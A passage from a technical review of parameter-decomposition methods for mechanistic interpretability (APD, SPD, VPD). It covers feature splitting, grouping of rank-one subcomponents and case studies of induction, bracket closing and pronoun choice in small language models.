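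This explanation is plausible. In SPD's version of the experiment, each of the 100 inputs is active 1% of the time, so on average one is active. If APD keeps about one component per data point, it cannot also keep a component that is always on, so it can include the output matrix only by dividing it among the components for particular inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that SPD's pieces match the network's weights more closely and do not mix in second inputs.

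Counting dimensions supports SPD too. The 100 inputs produce 100 activity patterns in 50 neurons. If each piece of the output matrix wrote the full result for one input, it would respond to its own pattern with an average strength of only ½, and other pieces would have to supply the rest. Giving each of the 100 outputs its own piece would mean treating activity on the wrong outputs as interference. Braun and colleagues did expect their components to filter out some interference, but it must be large if a layer of 50 neurons serves 100 inputs equally well. For a single active input, the squares of the wrong outputs must on average add up to at least the square of the right one. Removing all the other pieces would therefore delete at least half of what the layer writes, measured by squared size.

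SPD can also make APD's mistake. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the importance penalty too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece for each input. Many of these pieces kept a small importance for other inputs, and the reconstruction losses were high, which is a useful warning sign. With the penalty too low, several pieces of the input matrix were important for the same input. In the VPD paper, they trace the false splitting largely to SPD allowing masks to fall slightly below zero, which made training unstable. Most of the splitting disappeared when they prevented this.

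The output matrices still formed a single component when Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, SPD found 100 components for the input matrices and one component of rank 50 for the output matrices. With 17 neurons in each of three layers and 102 inputs, the output component had rank 51. These runs had more subcomponents available than they used, so the 100 pieces in the smaller model were probably not just a result of its limit of 100 subcomponents per matrix. However, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the multi-layer results depended on the random starting values.

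### What the compressed network computes

Both papers treated the 100 functions as mechanisms that a good decomposition should find. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the network computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

The random vectors for the inputs overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the residual stream leaks a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The layer of neurons can reduce the error by cancelling this leakage as well as by computing ReLUs. In effect, its target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects for the leakage.

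Bhagat and colleagues then trained the layer directly on this target so that they could vary M. A simple network could give each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignore the other 50, for an average loss of 0.0833 per input. When inputs were rarely active, the trained network did better than this only if M was not zero, and its advantage grew with the size of M up to a point. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the simple network's level, so M was not just helping the network to learn. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions where M has its largest effects.

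Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the network, since weights they derived from M alone reproduced the general pattern of losses but performed worse than the trained weights. Their results are still good evidence that the network does not contain 100 separate ReLU mechanisms in the intended sense. SPD's split of the input matrix into 100 pieces is consistent with this. The 100 input vectors lie in a 1,000-dimensional space and are almost certainly linearly independent, so the matrix can be split by input whatever the neurons do afterwards. For the output matrix, their finding supports a single block, because some of the activity on the "wrong" outputs usefully cancels leakage.

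*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) may provide a better test case. It trains a version of the same network with a loss that raises each error to the fourth power, so ignoring half of the inputs completely results in a high loss. The paper argues that the resulting network does compute in superposition, and it describes the weights using simple binary codes. Networks with hand-designed codes of the same type had a loss only about 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network, so an experimenter would know much more clearly what a decomposition should find.

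### A penalty that rewards splitting

VPD's frequency penalty makes the gap in the no-splitting argument matter more. The penalty on each subcomponent is s log₂(1 + s), up to a constant factor, where s is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is fully important. Suppose a subcomponent is important on 1,000 tokens, half of them days and half notes. If VPD can split it cleanly, each piece is important on 500 tokens.

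| Description | Importance loss | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, important on 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 9,967 |
| Two pieces, each important on 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2 × 500 × log₂(501) ≈ 8,969 |
| Two pieces, both important on all 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 2 × 1,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 19,934 |

VPD therefore favours splitting when the pieces can be removed on each other's tokens, and strongly discourages it otherwise. Partial overlap is enough to make a split raise the total loss. With the frequency penalty weighted half as much as the importance loss, a split into two equal pieces lowers the total loss only if both pieces are important together on fewer than about 80 of the 1,000 tokens.

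When a shared rule's inputs carry private codes, the importance loss is the same for one shared piece and two vocabulary-specific ones, but the frequency penalty is lower for the two. VPD's losses would therefore be lower overall for the description that hides the sharing. This does not establish that training finds such descriptions in practice, but it makes evidence against sharing less reliable. If VPD reports separate pieces for two vocabularies, the network may have separate copies of the rule, or it may have one shared rule whose inputs carry private codes.

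Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty to solve the opposite problem, in which unrelated circuits merge into one subcomponent, such as the one that responded to both "Sunday" and "ti". If the circuits are never needed together, the importance loss is the same whether or not they are merged. One theoretical construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. Without a further penalty, VPD's losses don't favor separating the eight circuits in a group. In the apparent mergers Bushnaq and colleagues saw in practice, a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its response was strongly positive and another when strongly negative.

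They also give a justification from description length. An error in a subcomponent does damage every time the network uses it. If the subcomponent is used s times, the bits of precision needed to keep the total damage below a fixed limit grow roughly in proportion to log₂ s. Multiplying by the number of uses gives a term of the form s log₂ s. However, they say they chose this form largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one.

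The penalty makes positive findings more informative, because a subcomponent that serves two vocabularies has stayed whole even though VPD's losses would reward any clean split. But some decompositions still seem to merge unrelated circuits, so a researcher has to check what the subcomponent does on each vocabulary before calling it a shared rule.

### More capacity but no more pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for feature splitting by decomposing the same language model with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main run. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, meaning ones active at least once per million tokens. (The main run's figure of about 10,000 uses a different threshold, based on average importance.) Reconstruction and the number of important subcomponents per token also stayed roughly constant. In transcoders, by contrast, the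 number of live units grew almost in proportion to the number available, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

This is strong evidence that VPD does not keep producing narrower pieces as its capacity grows, but it does not show that each rule is in one piece. When codes are linearly independent, a rule splits into one piece per item and no further. Seven days need at most seven pieces, or fourteen if the notes have their own, and extra capacity does not raise either limit. The count should therefore stay constant whether the rules are whole or VPD has already split them as far as the weights and data allow.

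In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how many units in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. They counted two units as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. In the smaller set of single-layer transcoders, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the larger set, but only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

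The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. When VPD runs differ only in their random starting values, a subcomponent's output direction has an average similarity of just 0.48 to its best match. If many subcomponents have no match above 0.5, few can have two, whether or not splitting has occurred. The similar percentages for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 help somewhat, but the constant number of live subcomponents is better evidence.

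### Several decompositions of the same weights

The low similarity between runs may mean that several decompositions fit the same network equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the hidden-identity model, any two perpendicular directions give a valid split of I, so the individual pieces are arbitrary, but they always sum to I. The 50 pieces of the output matrix in the compressed network are arbitrary in the same way, so treating each block as a single component loses nothing.

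Harmless ambiguity of this kind should disappear once related subcomponents are combined. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the rank-one pieces of their language model, the average similarity between runs rose only from 0.28 to 0.32, although they had not tuned their grouping method carefully. Much of the ambiguity may concern which computations belong together, which affects whether a rule appears shared.

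VPD is not unusually inconsistent for a method that trains on the network's final output. Transcoders trained this way had average similarities of 0.44 when each replaced one layer and 0.35 when each could write to several layers. The transcoders that scored 0.81 learned to reproduce each layer's activations instead, and the version that could write to several layers scored 0.61 with the same training. Matching activations gives a method much more information to fit, but some of that information does not affect the output, so the higher scores do not show that these transcoders found the network's real mechanisms.

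Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network can have many faithful decompositions, just as many settings of the weights can work equally well. They consider consistency between runs desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness. That priority seems reasonable for editing a model, but faithfulness alone is not enough to decide whether a rule is shared, because one faithful decomposition may contain a shared piece where another has two separate ones, as the example with private codes shows.

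A researcher can reduce this dependence on a particular run by comparing the activations for the two vocabularies. If the activations share directions that the layer uses, every exact decomposition must contain pieces that both vocabularies need, whatever the random starting values. In a real model, the activations would overlap only to some degree and the decomposition would be approximate, so the comparison would give an estimate instead of a proof. If the activations share no directions, the weights alone could still hold a single shared rule, but the ablation tests would not reveal it.

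## Grouping rank-one pieces into a whole rule

SPD and VPD produce only rank-one subcomponents, each in one weight matrix, so they split "next item" into at least two pieces even when the codes for the days lie on a circle. A rule that depends on an attention head's query, key, value and output matrices needs at least four subcomponents, one in each matrix. Researchers must decide which subcomponents belong to a rule before they can say that the network has a component for it.

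The choice of which pieces to group into a rule affects every test of sharing. If an experimenter removes only one of the two pieces of a rotation, the other still supplies part of most answers, so the experimenter has to remove both to see what the rule does.

APD's full-size components need no grouping. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents by eye, which worked because they knew what each toy model should contain. For instance, they treated the 50 output pieces of the compressed network as one block. The VPD paper introduces an explicit grouping procedure, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it in their own analyses because most subcomponents made sense individually.

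### The cost of a grouping

The procedure first makes every causal importance a yes or a no. By default, a subcomponent counts as important at a token position if its importance is above 0.01, and a group counts as important wherever any of its members does. The aim is then to find the grouping with the lowest cost

L = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it.

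Like APD's aims, this cost comes from the minimum description length principle. Someone who already has a list of all the groups only needs to know which ones the network uses at each position, which takes log₂k bits per group used. Someone who sees a single position without the list needs the weights of every group in use, and the number of weights in a group grows with rᵢ. The parameter α sets how much the length of this second description matters.

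Merging two groups shortens the description wherever the network needs both, because one name replaces two. If the network needs only one of them, merging makes the description longer, since it now includes the other group's unused weights.

### A rule and its two vocabularies

Suppose that days and notes share a rule made of two pieces, both important on every input. A third piece handles content for days and a fourth handles content for notes, each important on half of the inputs. If the decomposition contains only these four pieces, the possible groupings include the following.

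| Grouping | Cost per input | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pieces | 6 + 3α | 9 | 21 |
| Rule pieces together, day and note pieces separate | 3.17 + 3α | 6.17 | **18.17** |
| Rule and day pieces together, note piece separate | 1.5 + 3.5α | 5 | 19 |
| Rule pieces together, day and note pieces together | 2 + 4α | 6 | 22 |
| Everything together | 4α | **4** | 20 |

The two rule pieces belong together at any α, since merging them leaves one fewer component to name on every input and never adds unused weights. With α = 1, the grouping with the shortest description puts the content in the same component too, so the rule is no longer separate. With α = 5, the rule stays separate from both vocabularies.

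The optimal grouping changes twice as α increases. Below α = 3, it is a single group. Between 3 and about 3.34, it joins the rule to one vocabulary's content and leaves the other vocabulary's content out, although days and notes play identical roles in the example. Above about 3.34, the rule has a group of its own.

In a decomposition with 10,000 groups, naming a group takes 13.3 bits instead of 2. Adding the day piece to the rule then saves 13.3 bits on every day input and adds a penalty of α on every note input. With equal numbers of day and note inputs, the rule stays separate only if α is above about 13.3. If 90% of the inputs are days, the day piece joins the rule unless α exceeds about 120, while the note piece stays out once α exceeds about 1.5. The weights are the same in both cases, so a grouping that joins a rule to one vocabulary may only reflect how common that vocabulary is in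 the text.

### Merging pairs at random

Nobody can try every grouping of thousands of subcomponents. The procedure instead starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Let S be the sum of all the sᵢ, and let u be the number of positions at which at least one of groups i and j is important. Merging them changes the cost by

ΔL = (S − sᵢ − sⱼ) log₂((k − 1)/k) + u log₂(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log₂k + α[u(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ].

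The first term accounts for the shorter list of groups, the next two for naming the groups that merge, and the last for the extra weights. Instead of u, the VPD paper uses a symbol it defined earlier as the number of positions at which *both* groups are important. This must be a mistake, since every merge would then lower the cost.

Always choosing the merge with the lowest ΔL can lead to a poor final grouping, so the procedure adds randomness. It ranks all pairs from lowest to highest ΔL and picks the pair at rank J, counting from 0, with probability proportional to e^(−0.2J). With thousands of groups, it picks the first pair about 18% of the time and one of the first five about 63% of the time. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging began to raise L. It cannot undo a bad merge within a run.

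### Choosing α

Bushnaq and colleagues give a rule of thumb for two subcomponents that are important equally often. Let c be the probability that one is important when the other is. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂k)/2.

With 10,000 groups, two pieces merge at α = 1 once they overlap on 13% of their positions, while α = 10 requires an overlap of 60%. α therefore largely determines how big the components are, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. A claim that a rule forms one component, separate from its content, should at least hold across a reasonable range of α values.

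The rule of thumb also leaves out the saving from a shorter list, which is tiny for each group in use but applies to all of them. With VPD's roughly 10,000 live subcomponents and 205 important ones per position, any merge saves about 0.03 bits per position, even if the two pieces are never important together. With α = 1, merging two such pieces is therefore worthwhile if one or the other is important at fewer than about 3% of positions. Minimising the total number of bits can thus mean merging rare, unrelated pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

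Conversely, the cost does not particularly favour reuniting a rule that VPD has split by item. For example, the seven pieces of R for perpendicular codes are never important at the same position, so merging two of them improves the cost no more than merging any other two pieces that are equally rare and never coincide. The procedure can rebuild the rotation, because its two pieces always work together, but it has no basis for grouping the seven separate steps into one rule.

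### Rules that work across positions

The procedure only compares importances at the same token position, which is a serious limitation for rules that move information between positions. An attention head that closes brackets may use a key piece at the opening bracket and a query piece several tokens later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query and key pieces of an induction head might likewise never be important at the same position. The procedure counts no overlap between such pieces, even if one reliably accompanies the other.

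Such a rule would tend to split into two halves, one made of key and value pieces, which act where the information is stored, and one made of query and output pieces, which act where the network uses it. The group for left angle brackets in VPD's language model fits this pattern, since the members Bushnaq and colleagues list are all value pieces. Removing either half could break the rule for every vocabulary, so each half might pass the removal test without containing the whole rule.

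One could instead count how often a query piece at one position occurs with a key piece at the position being attended to. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that correlations across positions could be used, but they did not build this into their procedure.

### Ablating the pieces before grouping them

Grouping also happens too late to affect the ablations used in training, where VPD masks each subcomponent separately. If two unimportant subcomponents formed a single component, one mask would scale both, and the output would only have to be preserved when both have the same mask value.

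When two pieces of a rule cancel on some input, the whole rule has no effect there and could be scaled down freely, but VPD has to mark both pieces as important. Grouping them afterwards does not correct this, because a group counts as important wherever any member does, so a rule might seem necessary on inputs where it has no overall effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training and mask each group as a unit. That would remove the excess strictness, but the importances would then depend on the grouping, so a mistaken early merge could hide the evidence that it was wrong.

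### Important together, but for different reasons

A more basic objection is that subcomponents can be important at the same positions without doing the same job. Two unrelated subcomponents that are each important at 99% of positions have an overlap of at least about 99%, so with 10,000 groups the rule of thumb merges them for any α below about 650. Less extreme cases have the same problem, because the cost function does not correct for chance overlap. Two independent subcomponents that are each important at half of all positions have an overlap of 50%, which is enough for a merge if α is below about 6.6.

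In VPD's language model, some always-on query and key pieces attend to the previous token, whatever it is, and one output piece seems mainly to set the typical size of the activations. If the procedure merged such a piece with a shared rule, removing the group would damage nearly everything the model does, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the group contained no specific rule.

A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement of VPD worried that the method relies on components mattering at only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be useful at many. If that guess is right, those circuits are the hardest to tell apart by co-activity.

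Bushnaq and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but one of their measurements is relevant. For the matrices that feed MLP neurons, they measured the interaction between two subcomponents by multiplying how strongly the pair connects to the same neurons by how often both are important with large activations at the same position. Many of the strong interactions were between members of the same group. Most of the others involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This is weak support for the groups, because both the grouping and the measurement used co-activity. The overlap in neurons alone would be a more independent check.

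### Grouping by effect or by connection

Mayner directly compared co-activity with other measures of similarity in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment report hosted by Goodfire, where VPD's lead developers work. The experiment kept existing decompositions fixed and varied only the measure used to group their pieces. Mayner had predicted that a Fisher measure, which compares the pieces' effects on the output through gradients, would do best.

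The prediction failed on 20 decompositions of toy models. The scores below are 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, and every measure was given the correct number of groups.

| Measure of similarity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Co-activity, using the full range of importances | 0.99 |
| Co-activity, counting importances above 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Co-activity, counting importances above 0.01 | 0.76 |
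| K-FAC | 0.25 |
| Fisher | −0.01 |

Co-activity with VPD's default threshold of 0.01 did noticeably worse than the other two versions, so discarding the sizes of the importances may lose useful information. The test also favours co-activity, because in the models with several layers Mayner counted pieces as one mechanism if they served the same input feature, and such pieces naturally become important together. It also contains no unrelated always-on pieces, which co-activity could wrongly group together.

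The ranking reversed on 27 artificial decompositions with known groups. Fisher scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while co-activity scored about zero. Mayner treats this as a check on the measures rather than evidence that Fisher is better, because co-activity carried no information in these decompositions. In another constructed test, where pieces had independent triggers but similar effects on the output, co-activity beat Fisher by 0.48. Similarly, if two vocabularies have separate copies of a rule that produce the same kind of answer, a measure based only on effects could mistake the copies for one component.

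Mayner then divided VPD's language model into 1,024 groups, using either co-activity, K-FAC or another gradient-based measure. Keeping selected groups preserved the model's predictions best when the groups were based on co-activity. On prompts that required a closing delimiter, removing the relevant co-activity groups lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 7.4 and 8.3 nats more than removing the groups from the two alternatives. Each nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7.

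These results support co-activity as a practical choice, but they also fit the objection. Removing the co-activity groups disturbed unrelated text much more than removing the alternatives did. On one prompt that called for a closing round bracket, removing them lowered the bracket's log-probability by 18.3 nats, to a probability of at most about 1 in 85 million. Uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens would give the bracket a far higher probability. The removal must therefore have done more than erase the model's knowledge of which bracket to close, as expected if the groups also contained pieces with other functions. A planned comparison of interactions between pieces might have helped settle this, but the co-activity groups yielded none of the matched pairs it required.

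Connections between weights are another way to group pieces. *Weights Read and Write Features* splits all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and uses the interactions between what they read and write to link pieces in different attention heads. It applies this method to the heads that complete the sentences about John and Mary. These links could join query and key pieces that are never important at the same position. But a rule also reads from the pieces that translate its symbols and writes to the pieces that translate its answers, so following every link would group the content with the rule again. Removing linked pieces one at a time would help to separate the rule from the translation pieces, because losing a piece of the rule should impair performance on both days and notes, while losing a translation piece should impair only one.

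## Shared and content-specific weights in small language models

The evidence from language models consists of case studies, mostly of one four-layer model. They cover induction, attention to recent words, bracket closing and pronoun choice. In the attention layers, a few query and key pieces often serve many symbols, while more value pieces carry the content. Whether this amounts to a shared rule depends on what the experimenters removed and which inputs they compared.

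### Induction after a fixed cue

Christensen and Smith trained a toy transformer on a simplified version of induction, the rule "repeat what followed this item last time". The network has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs and 16-dimensional activations. Each sequence contains 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128, except for a special marker that appears twice, at a random position and at the end. The network must predict the token that followed the first marker. If # is the marker and the sequence is "k # p d r #", the answer is p.

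The solution has the same two steps as ordinary induction. In the first layer, p attends to the marker just before it, and in the second, the final marker attends to p and copies it.

SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix but used very few of them:

| Matrix | Pieces in the first layer | Pieces in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 11 |

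Each layer therefore uses one query piece and one key piece for all symbols. In the first layer, these pieces work by position. When Christensen and Smith left out the positional information for p, its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The eleven value pieces in the second layer carry the identity of the symbol the network has to copy.

On average about five of these eleven pieces are important at a time, so each serves about 59 of the 128 symbols rather than storing a single one. The earlier calculation for crowded codes gives a higher number. With 128 codes in 16 dimensions and no special arrangement, each piece should be important for at least 113 symbols. The number may be lower here because training arranged the codes so that each piece has no effect on many of them at once, or because SPD left out contributions too small to change the answer.

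The toy task is easier than full induction because the cue is always the same marker. With one query piece and one key piece, a head can check whether the current token is the marker and whether an earlier token came after a marker. Those two pieces don't let it compare arbitrary items with each other, which may be why Merullo and colleagues found that no single piece stood out for induction in GPT-2 small. The task also has only one vocabulary, so the result shows that a copying rule need not be split by symbol, but it doesn't show whether two vocabularies would share the rule.

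The decomposition reproduces the network's answers almost perfectly. With each piece scaled by its importance, the KL divergence from the original output was about 0.0001. The attention pattern also matched closely in the second layer (0.002) but less well in the first (0.385). This mismatch probably matters little, because the answer depends on first-layer attention only at the token after the marker.

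*Weights Read and Write Features* reports an induction piece in GPT-2 small, in the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary. It is part of an induction head's output matrix. This piece and one from a duplicate-token head feed into an inhibition head, one of the heads that Merullo and colleagues found to carry a name's position. The method found both pieces without labels for the circuit. But the sentences repeat only names, so they do not show whether the induction piece would also work for other kinds of symbol.

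### Two athletes in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". So little text leaves most of the weights unused, and SPD could use them to build a shortcut from the name to the sport that does not exist in the original model. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith used the decomposed versions of only a random subset of the matrices at a time and kept the others in their original form, so that a shortcut could not depend on the rest of the decomposition.

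The two sentences needed 96 pieces in total. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were important only for Bryant, one on the token "obe" and one on "Bryant", and another was important only on "Woods". Suppressing an athlete's pieces sharply lowered the probability of the right sport but had little effect on the other sentence. Christensen and Smith also checked the edit on 100 other facts, some about other athletes, and unrelated examples were largely unaffected. The model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the Woods piece helps the model recall the sport from the athlete but not the athlete from the sport.

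These pieces are clearly content-specific, but Christensen and Smith were looking for pieces unique to one sentence. Both sentences link an athlete to a sport, so some of the other pieces might implement this link for both. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Attention to recent tokens

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a whole four-layer model, which gives a broader view. About 205 of the model's 9,972 live pieces are important at each token. The decomposition breaks down under a long search for harmful masks, so its account of any one behaviour may be incomplete.

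The second attention layer has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, which determine where the model attends, but 226 live value pieces and 97 live output pieces, which determine what it copies. No query or key piece belongs entirely to one of the layer's six heads, although some are concentrated in one or two.

The most widely used pair consists of a query piece that is important on 96.7% of tokens and a key piece that is important on 99.8%. Because this model uses rotary position embeddings, the pair's contribution to an attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The pair raises the score for nearby tokens and has a weak or negative effect on distant ones. This effect is strongest in a head that places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also appears in several other heads.

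To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query pieces one at a time. Removing the always-on piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other piece made no distinguishable difference. When they instead subtracted the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, attention to recent tokens disappeared across heads.

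The rule "attend to recent tokens" applies to almost any symbol, and the network seems to store it once for several heads. But both pieces are always active, so their importance on every vocabulary is weak evidence that they encode a shared rule. The removal test is also incomplete because it measured attention rather than predictions.

The same query piece also interacts with another key piece to produce a second behaviour. This key piece is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair tends to have its strongest effect at longer distances, so it directs attention back to earlier boundaries in the text. The two behaviours differ only in their key pieces, so removing the query piece would disturb both.

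Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what the heads copy. The directions that different heads read from were about as similar as those of random matrices, or less similar. The heads may therefore share the weights that select recent tokens while copying different information from those tokens. The differences were small, and the researchers consider this weak evidence.

### One query for "it is" and "there is"

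A less frequent query piece in the same layer gives a clearer example of partial sharing. It responds to forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems" and "remains". This includes the verb in both "she is" and "it is", but the piece usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". A query piece can affect the output only if some key matches it, and Bushnaq and colleagues found two key pieces that do.

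One of these key pieces is important on "it". The other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The model thus uses a single query piece for several phrases, with key pieces that are partly specific to particular words. The same four value pieces are most likely to be important alongside either key piece, while a fifth accompanies only the key piece for "there". In the example of the days and notes, this corresponds to case C, where some weights are shared and some are private.

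The evidence comes from observing when the pieces are important and how strongly they interact, but no removal experiment supports it. The rule is also cruder than the grammar it resembles, because a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The pieces therefore seem to match words rather than grammatical constructions.

### Closing an angle bracket

Different kinds of bracket are an obvious place to look for a shared rule. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text "< u , v", and it assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. They held the pieces fixed and trained new importances for this one prediction, using both random and harmful masks. The search kept 158 pieces, most of which appear to specialise in closing delimiters, in angle brackets, or in closing angle brackets.

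They also removed selected pieces from the original model:

| Pieces removed | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One MLP piece in the third layer | 0.243 |
| One MLP piece in the last layer | 0.158 |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 |
| Attention outputs in the second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in the third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs in the last layer, except one that sets the typical size of activations | 0.498 |

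The two MLP pieces act almost independently. Removing them separately divides the odds of the angle bracket by 3.8 and 6.4, and removing both divides the odds by 25, close to the product of the two. With both removed, the model gives more probability to other delimiters, such as a closing round bracket. The two pieces therefore seem to determine which bracket to close, while other weights determine that something needs closing.

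The attention results support this division. Without the third layer's attention outputs, the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. Some increase is unavoidable, because other tokens must take up the probability that the angle bracket loses. If they all did so in proportion to their original probabilities, each would become 2.2 times as likely. The round bracket becomes 3.5 times as likely and the square bracket 5 times, so the probability shifts disproportionately to other closing brackets.

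Removing the second layer's attention outputs instead makes the end of the document the most likely continuation, with a probability of only 0.056. These outputs may supply the information that a bracket is open at all, although removing them may also have damaged the model more generally.

The query and key pieces on this prompt are mostly general. In the second layer, they are the always-on pair for recent tokens and the key piece for boundaries. In the third layer, two of the four key pieces respond to opening brackets of several kinds and to opening quotation marks. Information from the second layer helps to trigger the third layer's queries, so the two layers work partly in sequence. The value and output pieces are more mixed:

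| Attention pieces | Serve several kinds of delimiter | Serve mainly angle brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer, value | Two for delimiters including commas, one for opening brackets | Three for angle brackets, one that also responds to a few other delimiters |
| Second layer, output | Three for lists, brackets or markup | One for an angle bracket that is still open |
| Third layer, value | Two for angle and curly brackets, quotation marks and links, and others for opening delimiters in general | Two from the group for left angle brackets |
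| Third layer, output | Two for any opening delimiter that is still open | Most of a set of eight, which respond to angle brackets and related markup |

This arrangement resembles a shared rule with a marker for the vocabulary, since general weights find the open bracket and more specific weights identify its type. VPD's frequency penalty would have favoured splitting the general pieces cleanly by bracket type, so the absence of such a split is evidence that bracket types share them.

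However, this evidence all comes from one prompt, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not compare types of bracket systematically. They inferred the role of most pieces from the texts that activate them. A proper test would repeat the analysis with "( u , v" and "[ u , v" and check which pieces recur. It would then remove the general key pieces of the third layer and check whether the model stops closing every kind of bracket but can still copy the symbols.

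### A princess and a prince

Bushnaq and colleagues used pronouns to make a more direct comparison. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search like the one for the bracket found 150 pieces that matter for this prediction.

Two routes through these pieces contribute most. The gender route carries information from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Its query and key pieces are nearly always on, so the attention is generic, and a value piece supplies the gender. Removing the output piece at the end of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The verb route responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

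After "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the search found 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces found for the princess, 95 are also among those 160, at the same position in the sentence. These shared pieces include the verb route but not the route that carries the female gender. This is roughly what one would expect if the model combined a general pronoun rule with separate information about gender.

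The overlap of 95 pieces is hard to interpret without a baseline. The two sentences differ in only one word before the pronoun, so pieces that handle "The" or "lost", or that are always active, could appear in both. Comparing against an unrelated sentence of the same length would show how much overlap to expect by default. The researchers also penalised important pieces less heavily in the search on the prince sentence, so that search may have kept some pieces that the other dropped.

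They then repeated the search without random or harmful masks. This time they asked only that the right pronoun be likely when each piece is multiplied by its importance. For the princess, six pieces were enough. The table gives the probability of "her" when different masks are applied to the rest of the model:

| Masks | With six important pieces | With 150 important pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
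| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Harmful | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces look like a small shared circuit. With the other pieces off and no further training, they also predict "her" after "The lady lost" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.275 with random masks.

The collapse under harmful masks shows why this interpretation is wrong. The masks alter only pieces that are supposedly unimportant to the small circuit, yet they can make the right answer almost impossible. The six pieces can raise the probability of "her", but they cannot suppress the model's other pathways, which would predict different words. With those pathways switched off, the small circuit even outperforms the full model, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard such unusually good scores as a further sign that a circuit is unfaithful. Noise probably does not explain the collapse, since the search took only four steps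 and the larger set of pieces performed much better under it.

A small circuit can also understate sharing. For the prince, the search without harmful masks again kept six pieces, none of which is among the six for the princess. Someone who compared only these small circuits would conclude that the two predictions share nothing, although the larger sets have 95 pieces in common. Even for the verb, the small circuits contain different pieces, two from the third layer's MLP for the princess and two from the first layer's for the prince. All four belong to the verb route in the larger set for the princess, so each search seems to have kept a different part of the same route.

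The prince's six pieces respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, so they also do not simply encode "male". Given "The princess lost" with only these pieces active, the model predicts "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that "his" is the default unless the text contradicts it. In that case, only the female gender would need a strong signal of its own, so the two genders would not be two vocabularies with matching content pieces.

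Good performance from a small circuit alone is therefore not enough to show that several vocabularies share it. Such performance shows that the circuit's pieces are sufficient when everything else is off, but not that the intact model relies on them for each vocabulary, or that the pieces left out are specific to other content. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by masking. It affects Lepori and colleagues' work less, because they also removed each subnetwork from the full model and tested what remained.

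### Edits to single pieces

If a piece of a model is separate from the rest, changing it should not disturb much else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. Six pieces in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers edited one of the six so that it writes a direction promoting the letter "o" instead of its original direction. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

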